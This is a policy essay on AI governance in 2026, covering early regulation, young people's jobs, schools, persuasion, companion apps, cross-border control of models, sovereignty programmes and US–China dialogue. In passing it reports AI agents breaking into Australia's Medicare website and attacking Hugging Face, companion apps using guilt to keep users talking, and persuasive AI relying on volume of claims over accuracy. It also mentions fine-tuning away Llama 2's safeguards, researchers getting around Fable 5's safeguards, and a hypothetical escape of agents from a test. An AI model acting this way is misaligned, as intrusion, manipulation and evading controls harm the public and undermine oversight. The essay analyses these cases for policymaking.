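Winter and Bullock think a government can prepare to regulate before it knows what it will have to regulate, a strategy they call radical optionality. For now, the state would put few limits on what companies may build. It would spend heavily on expert staff, testing and the secure handling of sensitive information, and pass laws requiring companies to report to it. A government that waits for proof of danger before it starts preparing will be unable to act on that proof when it arrives.

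The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that the burden would have been small, with about five companies having to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Their argument about money is less convincing. They want governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount, arguing that the stakes are so high that even a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost. The same reasoning would justify nearly any programme that somebody believed might help, so a finance minister could not use it to choose which ones to fund. Money is also only part of the difficulty, because governments hire slowly.

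The main objection to acting early, which Winter and Bullock raise themselves, is that early rules often lock in the wrong target. The American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 dealt with home taping, and became mostly obsolete when people began to copy music on personal computers. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the veto, DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments and the price of the chips, so the gap was smaller than it looks, but the threshold would still have become outdated. The EU's AI Act lets officials update many details, but its basic decision to regulate models instead of companies is fixed in law, and it is often unclear whether an altered model counts as a new one.

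Winter and Bullock propose letting an agency define which models a law covers and revise the definition as AI changes. Officials can do this faster than legislators, though voters have less influence over them. A reporting law can still miss incidents it was meant to catch, as California's would probably have missed the Medicare break-in. But reporting rules are the better starting point by Collingridge's test. If a reporting rule is too broad, companies file some useless paperwork, and the authority can narrow the rule the next year. A mistaken safety standard could keep a good medical tool off the market or force companies to spend years on the wrong precautions.

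Waiting is also risky, because companies make design decisions in the meantime that are hard to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues cite the early internet as an example of choices that shaped everything built afterwards. Winter and Bullock argue nearly the opposite, that the American government did well to leave the internet alone. Light regulation probably helped the internet to grow, but the first email standards included no way to verify who had sent a message, and engineers are still adding protections against the fraud this made possible.

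On 10 November 2026, Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. Frontier companies would have to allow independent tests of their models and notify the government quickly of incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has not said which models the law will cover, how quickly companies must report or when the duties will begin. The agent in the Medicare breach ran on an internal model, so a law limited to products on sale in Australia would not apply to it. The bill is due in parliament in 2027, and the Australian Computer Society has already asked where the government will find people qualified to do the testing.

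## Which changes in work, schools and public opinion can governments steer?

Governments have the most influence where millions of choices pass through a few organisations, such as an exam board or the maker of a popular app. They have the least influence over hiring, where each employer decides privately whom to take on. Economists still disagree about whether AI has made it harder for young people to find a first job, and the answer affects which policies could help.

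### One decision or many

A government with a suitable law could have forbidden OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which was a single decision by one company. A fall in the number of trainee accountants would come from thousands of firms each advertising one fewer post, and some of their managers may not know how much AI had to do with it. Changes in schools and public opinion also come from many separate choices, as when pupils let a chatbot write their essays or readers ask one about the news.

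Most AI laws are poorly suited to changes in work, schools and public opinion. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that legislators have borrowed from fields such as product safety and data protection, and that laws protecting individual rights can do little about effects on society as a whole, such as a change in how people debate politics. A graduate who gets no interview because the job no longer exists has no faulty product to complain about and no decision to appeal.

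States have changed mass behaviour before, but slowly. Nearly half of British adults smoked in 1974, and about 12 per cent did in 2023. Successive governments taxed tobacco, banned its advertising and banned smoking in pubs and offices, but never made it illegal for adults to smoke. The decline took half a century, whereas AI tools spread through offices and schools in under four years.

### Is AI taking young people's first jobs?

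The best-known evidence comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily a language model could automate their tasks, then tracked employment in each group by age.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10 per cent. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would now employ 110 young people for every 100 they employed in 2022, but they employ 89, which is 19 per cent fewer. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier.

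Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 per cent. Companies hired fewer young people but did not push out more than before. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and stayed flat or rose where people mainly use it to help with the work. One possible reason is that AI replaces book knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, more easily than knowledge gained on the job.

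Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot prove that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and when the researchers allowed for this, the fall in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. For 2022 to 2024, a large government survey shows a gap of about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll records. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT's release. But the boom had fully reversed by late 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

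### The case for remote work as the cause

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that working from home leads companies to prefer experienced workers, because beginners are harder to supervise remotely and learn more slowly. The jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with, so the effects of remote work and AI are easy to confuse.

Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, AI and remote work each seemed to explain a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires in highly exposed occupations, relative to barely exposed ones. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained and most of the effect of AI disappeared. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later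 hired fewer juniors.

The timing supports them. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. But that early start cannot explain why the gap has kept widening since. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for remote work, their estimate fell only from 18 to 15 points. They also found the same pattern in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

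One team counts people on payrolls up to June 2026, and the other counts job advertisements and new hires on online career profiles up to 2025. Neither can tell whether a particular employer gave a beginner's work to AI. Cappelli, an employment researcher quoted by Fortune, says Lambert and Schindler measure remote work only very indirectly and AI use even less well. He adds that, from what employers tell him, AI is mainly an excuse for cuts they already wanted to make. A better study would compare similar firms that did and did not adopt AI. Humlum and Vestergaard did something close to this in Denmark by linking surveys of AI use to official employment records. They found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, but their data end well before the newest AI agents appeared.

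Research also suggests that AI is not causing the rise in unemployment among young people. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that unemployment among young graduates rose as remote jobs spread, and that AI did not explain the rise. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

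These findings are consistent with the payroll records. The total number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only 2 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses in more exposed ones. Unemployment statistics would not show such a change, even if it were harmful, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed.

### What a government can do about hiring

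If remote work is the main cause, employers can repair much of the damage by training and mentoring beginners better, as the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* suggests. If AI is the main cause, this may not be enough, because firms have less work for beginners to do. Making young workers cheaper to employ would help in either case, so governments don't have to wait for economists to agree. Between 2007 and 2009, Sweden roughly halved the payroll tax employers paid for young workers. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) found that this raised young people's employment rate by two to three percentage points. The policy was expensive because the government also gave up tax on young people whom firms would have employed anyway.

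Retraining has a mixed record. Programmes that prepare carefully chosen applicants for particular industries have raised earnings by more than 10% in randomised trials, while general training schemes have often done little. Training also does not create jobs, and young people without experience need an employer who will take them on, so paid apprenticeships probably suit them better than courses. Governments can offer some apprenticeships themselves, since about one in seven American employees works for federal, state or local government.

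Governments have more power over how employers use AI on people who already have a job. European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made only by a machine. California's legislature voted in 2025 to stop employers from dismissing or disciplining workers based only on software output. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill as too broad, and legislators took up a narrower version in 2026. Courts can enforce a ban on dismissal by AI alone, because a dismissed worker knows what has happened and can complain. But a manager can comply by approving the software's list of dismissals without reading it. The ban also doesn't help young people whom no firm has hired, and the payroll records suggest they are the ones losing out.

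Rules on hiring software are harder to enforce. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use such software to publish an independent audit for racial and sexual bias. Wright and colleagues (2024) had students check 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell whether a firm without a published audit is breaking the law or is not covered by it. Engin and colleagues describe the general case, in which a state formally claims authority but has no practical way to verify that anyone obeys.

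Even basic information about automation's effect on jobs is hard to get. In 2025 New York State began asking companies that announce mass lay-offs to tick a box if automation was a reason, and Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none had ticked it. The American government's monthly household survey is too small to track groups such as 23-year-old programmers, so the best evidence comes from a private payroll firm. Better data would be cheap to collect, because employers already report each worker's wages to the state, and most states could ask them to add the job title.

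A democratic government cannot order a law firm that wants ten trainees to hire twenty. It can only make the other ten cheaper to hire, or hire them itself.

### AI in schools

A trial in a Turkish secondary school shows how much the design of an AI tool matters. In 2023 Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils four 90-minute maths sessions. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, others used a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the rest used one that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided stating the answer.

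In a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, pupils practised with books, an ordinary chatbot or an AI tutor. During practice, pupils with the chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the book group, while the tutor group did about as well as the book group. Many pupils with the chatbot had asked it for answers, and they did not realise that they had learnt less.

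The trial covered one school and a model from 2023, and even the better tool produced no gain in the exam. Other trials are more encouraging. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in which pupils worked with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Their scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The comparison group got no extra lessons, though, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.

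Governments can decide which tools schools buy, and they can reverse those decisions. South Korea introduced AI textbooks in March 2025. Teachers complained of errors and extra work, and in August the national assembly downgraded the books to optional material. About half of the schools that had adopted them stopped using them. Estonia, by contrast, began in September 2025 to give upper-secondary pupils a version of ChatGPT adapted for education, along with training for their teachers.

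Ministries have little control over what pupils do at home. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 88 per cent of British undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Teachers cannot reliably detect such use. OpenAI withdrew its detection tool in 2023 after it recognised only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. Schools that relied on such tools would punish some honest pupils and miss most AI-written work.

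Ministries can respond to chatbots by changing how they examine pupils. In the 2010s England moved most GCSEs, the qualifications pupils take at 16, from coursework to supervised exams, for reasons unrelated to AI. A pupil who expects a written exam without a chatbot has a strong reason to learn the material, even if chatbots are available at home. But a three-hour exam cannot test whether someone can research and revise a long piece of work. China goes further in controlling exam conditions. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, which some 13 million candidates took, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent stopped their chatbots from answering questions from photographs.

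### Persuasion

The strongest test of AI's power to change minds is a set of four experiments with nearly 7,000 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, had them chat by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then asked again. Participants were not told whether this was a person or an AI. A separate group chatted with AI about a non-political topic, as a baseline.

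The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on full pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the policy, in points out of 100 |
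|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what it would have written in their place. They improved too little for the researchers to rule out chance. The gap between them and the AI closed only when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to human length. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how many people changed their minds than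 the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an amount too small to detect. Neither AI nor the canvassers still affected donations. A change that fades in months could still matter to a campaign that reaches voters in the final week. But the participants were paid to read long messages for 14 minutes, and a campaign would have to get voters to do the same. The human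 persuaders were also strangers who could only type. A friend, a trusted doctor or a canvasser on the doorstep might do better.

Governments often start with labels. The European Union requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, which helps against impersonation. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. To enforce a law against false claims, the state would have to decide during an election which claims are false, and in the United States such a law would probably violate the right to free speech. Hackenburg and colleagues think accuracy will depend mostly on the companies that train and operate the models. They also warn that these companies could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government that told the companies which positions to allow would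 have the same power.

### News

In 2025, only 7 per cent of people across 48 countries used a chatbot for news each week, according to a survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford. Among those under 25, the figure was 15 per cent. The answers are often unreliable. In a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers and found a significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Newer models may do better.

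The larger effect may be on newspapers' income. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of searches that showed an AI summary, and in 15 per cent of those that did not. People search for different things in the two cases, so the summary may not explain the whole difference. A regulator can act here because one company decides to put the summary at the top of the page, even though millions of readers choose whether to click. In January 2026 Britain's competition authority proposed that Google should let publishers keep their articles out of its AI summaries without disappearing from its search results.

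### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, 72 per cent of teenagers had tried one. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In another study, De Freitas and other colleagues found that when users said goodbye, more than a third of the replies from popular companion apps used guilt or other manipulation to keep them talking.

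Unlike hiring decisions, these conversations pass through a small number of apps, so governments have acted quickly. Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, an American companion app, to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023 and later fined its maker €5 million. Since January 2026, California has required companion services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, to remind users they know are minors to take a break. The law also lets injured users sue.

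China's rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go further. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft would have required services to remind users to pause after two hours, get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship, and have a person take over when a user talked of suicide. The *South China Morning Post* reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would switch off user-created humanlike agents in their apps. The rules thus changed what two of the country's largest technology companies offered before anyone had to enforce them in court, though adults who found the agents helpful also lost them.

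A ban on companion apps would leave gaps. People also confide in general-purpose assistants, so a law would have to define when an assistant becomes a companion. The law would miss open-weight models that people run as companions at home. Running a model at home takes some skill, though, so a rule for the popular apps would probably protect most children.

### The four abilities compared

| Ability | Work | Schools | Public opinion, including companions |
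|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what is happening | Partial: payroll records show who has a job, but employers rarely admit or know whether AI was the reason | Partial: exams show what pupils have learnt, but teachers cannot tell who used AI at home | Weak: conversations are private, and the companies hold the records |
| Set a rule | Partial: the law can restrict dismissal by software, but cannot make a private firm create a job | Strong: in most countries public authorities choose the curriculum, the exams and the tools schools buy | Partial: rules for apps are easy to write, but rules on what AI may argue threaten free speech |
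| Enforce it | Stronger for dismissals than for hiring, because rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them | Strong in the exam hall and weak at home, where nobody supervises | Strong against a few popular apps, weak against open-weight models and covert campaigns |
| Undo what has happened | Weak: firms can start hiring again, but people who missed their first years of experience stay behind | Partial: a ministry can drop a tool within months, but pupils have to catch up on what they did not learn | Partial: a company can change an app overnight and most persuasion fades, but a newspaper that has closed rarely reopens |

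## Can a country govern AI that is built or run elsewhere?

A country can control much of how people and businesses within its borders use foreign AI. It has far less influence over how a foreign company builds a model, and it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The European Union can put pressure on foreign companies because they want to sell to its 450 million residents. Smaller countries have to rely more on open-weight models, their own models or agreements between governments. So far, these have given them only partial control.

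### How foreign AI crosses a border

Most foreign AI reaches its users over the internet. When a student in Kenya asks a chatbot a question, a data centre in Texas may compute the answer. Kenya has jurisdiction (the legal authority to make and apply rules) over services offered to its residents, and the United States has jurisdiction over the company and its computers. Kenya can order local internet providers to block the service, but it cannot inspect the data centre, and it cannot collect a fine from a company with no assets in Kenya unless another country helps.

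In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing the data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the parameters of DeepSeek's models. Two years earlier, OpenAI had changed its service to satisfy the same authority because it wanted to keep its Italian users.

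When someone downloads a model and runs it on a computer in their own country, that country's law applies. If an Italian bank used a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model to discriminate unlawfully between borrowers, Italy could punish the bank just as if it had written the software. But DeepSeek would have no part in running that copy and might not know the bank was using it.

An AI agent can also act on a country's computers from abroad, without any local user. Most states claim jurisdiction over crimes that take effect on their territory, so Australia had jurisdiction when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare website. But computer-crime laws usually require that a person meant to gain unauthorised access, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did. The evidence is also likely to be in another country. Police can request it under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, but this often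 takes months.

Chesterman observes that AI mostly changes activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, such as medicine or banking. A country therefore often has a relevant law but has difficulty applying it to someone abroad.

### Selling to Europe

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It also covers a foreign company whose system produces results for use in the EU, so an employer cannot avoid the rules by having a computer in Texas rank its applicants in Madrid. Most foreign developers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU who answers to the authorities. The Commission can fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The limit would be $900 million for a company with annual revenue of $30 billion,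 which was Anthropic's annualised figure in spring 2026.

The EU can make foreign companies follow its rules as long as European sales are worth more to them than the cost of obeying. Companies can also withhold a product from Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model it released in 2025, gives no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Europeans could still find copies online, so the restriction mainly affected businesses that comply with licences.

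The United States has tried to discourage the EU's approach. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That December his trade representative listed European companies that might face restrictions in retaliation, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the EU's digital laws, from entering the country. These threats were mostly about social media rules and digital taxes, but they would work as well against the AI Act, because Europe buys its most advanced AI chips and much of its cloud computing from American companies.

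Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states often have more reason to rely on powerful companies than to restrain them, which would explain why the US government defends American companies abroad.

It is hard to tell how much the pressure has achieved. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses, but the missing technical standards are enough to explain the delay. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to American frontier companies, began on schedule.

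A small country has much less to bargain with. Suppose a rule requires a company to spend $20 million a year on safety reports and local staff, regardless of how many customers it has. Spread over the EU's population, that is about 4 cents per resident. In New Zealand, with just over 5 million people, it is nearly $4, and many companies would leave. Canada has 40 million people, but when it passed a law in 2023 requiring large platforms to pay news publishers, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there instead.

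Since January 2026 South Korea has required large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, but its AI law caps fines at 30 million won, about $20,000. A small country would probably do better to copy the EU's rules, because companies that already follow them could comply at little extra cost. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European standards the "Brussels effect". But officials in Brussels would then decide what the small country's rules contain.

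### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Users abroad also depend on the company's own government. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

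The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards, a problem Anthropic considered narrow. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model. It also warns that such an order can reach software that calls a model automatically. A factory in France could therefore lose an ordering system that relies on the model, even if its staff never use chatbots.

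Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. At first, the government cleared Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only for American organisations. According to MLex (2026), Anthropic promised to coordinate with Washington before giving more foreign partners access. DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Other countries where people used these models had no legal right to a say in these decisions.

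### Models that nobody can recall

No government could have switched off an open-weight model in this way. The parameters of DeepSeek's R1 take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on an external hard drive. Each copy is complete and works without an internet connection, and the developer has no list of who holds one. The developer can take down its own download page, but people keep sharing copies, often altered and under new names.

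In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the parameters on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. Users with a copy of a model can also remove its safeguards by training it a little further. Gade and colleagues did this to one version of Llama 2 for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023).

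A government can still reach the people and companies around an open-weight model:

- **Hosts.** Most people download models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face. A government with jurisdiction over a site can order it to remove a model. This deters casual users, but a determined one will find a site in another country.
- **Businesses.** The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips, so most users rent access from a cloud company, which has an address and customer records. Regulators can also set rules for a hospital or bank that uses such a model.
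- **Users.** The police can prosecute someone who commits a crime with a model at home, though usually only after the harm.

Only the government of the developer's country can easily prevent the next release. For many of the strongest open-weight models, that government is China's.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they had lagged by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months. In July, AISI put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. These figures may understate the gap, because developers can train models to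 do well on public tests. But in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the closed models that companies pay for.

Withholding a dangerous model can protect the public only until open-weight models catch up. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software flaws. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, one with similar skill would have arrived between August and November. The lag is an average, so such a model may not have arrived then, but it suggests that governments have only months to get the flaws repaired.

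### The case for and against open release

The strongest argument for open-weight models is that their users do not depend on a supplier. The American order of 12 June would not have affected a hospital that ran one on its own computers, and its patients' records would have stayed on site. Outside researchers can study such a model closely, and a university can adapt it to a language that frontier companies neglect. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Beijing is using the appeal of open models to win over other countries.

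The independence applies only to the version a country already has. If the developer stops publishing, that version keeps working but soon falls behind.

The main argument against open release is that mistakes are permanent, because a developer cannot close a criminal's account or add a safeguard when the model is a copy on someone else's computer. Supporters reply that the risk should be compared with what criminals can already do using search engines and closed models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made this point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and found that the research then available was not good enough to measure the added risk.

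Releasing a model openly probably adds little risk in most cases and has considerable benefits. The case for openness is much weaker for a model that can break into well-defended networks, at least until companies have repaired the flaws it can find. But one country cannot enforce this distinction alone, because a model released openly in any country becomes available in all of them.

### What AI sovereignty programmes buy

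AI sovereignty is a country's ability to obtain, run and govern AI without depending on foreign companies or governments. Many governments now pay for models or computing power of their own. The programmes in South Korea, India and Switzerland differ greatly in cost, but all three run on imported chips.

| Programme | Public cost | What the country gets | What it still imports |
|---|---|---|---|
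| South Korea's foundation model project, from 2025 | About 530 billion won ($380 million) | Models that Korean companies train from scratch | Nvidia chips, with a plan for 260,000 more across government and industry |
| IndiaAI Mission, from 2024 | About 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years | Subsidised use of some 38,000 chips, and models for Indian languages | Nearly all the chips, mostly American designs |
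| Switzerland's Apertus model, 2025 | About 100 million francs for the supercomputer, which also serves other sciences | An open-weight model with published training data and methods | More than 10,000 Nvidia chips in the supercomputer |

Even AI models are hard to build entirely within one country. In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped Naver, the country's best-known internet company, from its project to build domestic AI models, partly because Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

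Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works, argues that owning a model or a data centre is only part of sovereignty. The owner may still need foreign chips, software tools and updates. A state with full legal authority over a public service may have no practical way to change the service's supplier, since moving to another cloud company can mean rewriting programs, transferring large amounts of data and retraining staff. National statistics on computing power give little indication of whether a country could make such a change.

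If an American company withdrew its chatbot tomorrow, all three countries could fall back on a weaker model run by organisations that answer to their own courts. If the United States stopped selling them chips, their existing ones would work for several more years, but they could not easily train larger models or serve many more users. The countries therefore still depend on foreign suppliers, but the programmes give them valuable time, because a cutoff would hurt them over years rather than within hours.

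American policy in November 2026 showed that the second danger is real. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a rule announced on 16 November requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries, but a Malaysian company building a data centre for Malaysians would need a licence too. Four days later, Trump said that the government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carried this out, the five countries could not count on American companies to build data centres there instead.

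Segal doubts that middle-sized powers can achieve sovereignty. If frontier models keep needing huge amounts of energy, chips and money, and if AI then helps to improve itself, countries that are behind will never catch up. Being behind matters less for tasks that an older model does well, such as drafting letters about taxes, but it matters a great deal for defending a country's computers against attackers who have the newest models.

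### What governments have agreed

A rule that every country enforced would solve many of these problems, but many countries have not joined even the existing agreements. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven prominent international initiatives on AI and found that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all of them, while about a hundred states had joined none. The initiatives were mostly declarations of principle, which no court enforces.

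The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, mainly covers governments' own use of AI. It lets each member decide how to deal with private companies and excludes national security. The UN's Global Digital Compact, adopted the same month, commits states to bring their laws on technology into line with human rights but only "calls on" companies to respect them. Chesterman, who worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that governments did not want anything more ambitious and had no money for it.

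The compact did lead to a dialogue in which all UN members can discuss AI policy, and to a scientific panel that will assess the evidence, as the climate panel does for global warming. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against, and the panel first met in July. It can give governments without their own experts a shared account of the risks, but it has no right to inspect companies.

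An agreement between just the United States and China could cover most frontier AI development. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had about 15 per cent, according to Segal. Limits on the largest training runs would be easier to check than promises about what models will do, because satellites can see large data centres, which use as much electricity as a city. Neither government has proposed such limits.

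### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. The two announcements, both reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

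The channel seems to have made little progress since. In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, still listed setting it up as an aim of the next talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The next day Trump announced they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

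Bessent later said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement in 2024, on decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. VOA also quotes Trump's declaration that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. As December began, the two sides had published a promise to talk and to warn each other, but no common rule for AI companies. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents are expected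 to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month.

A working hotline between the two governments could still prevent a disaster. If AI agents escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to judge quickly whether this was an accident or an act of war, and a phone call could help. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

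Governments also can't use the channel to share information they don't have. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, Washington would probably have had nothing to report until OpenAI noticed the attack, a week after it ended.

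## What happens when governments depend on AI companies for tools and taxes?

Governments buy their most capable AI from a few private companies, and in future they may also depend on those companies for much of their tax revenue. In 2026 the US government fell out with one supplier, Anthropic, and replaced it within about seven months because rival companies sold similar models. Tax revenue would be harder to replace. Most states get most of their revenue from taxes on work, and if AI did much of that work, they would have to tax the owners of AI instead. Some researchers fear that states would then have less reason to look after their citizens.

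### How governments come to depend on a supplier

A ministry that wants a frontier model can choose from perhaps half a dozen companies. Changing later is as costly as moving to another cloud company, and security officials may also need months to approve the new model. Most AI services run on cloud computing, where customers rarely switch. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the British cloud market, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed supplier in a year.

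Dependence also limits what a government can find out. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud service and read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the breach only because it had paid extra for detailed activity logs. An official review board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, but the government remained a customer.

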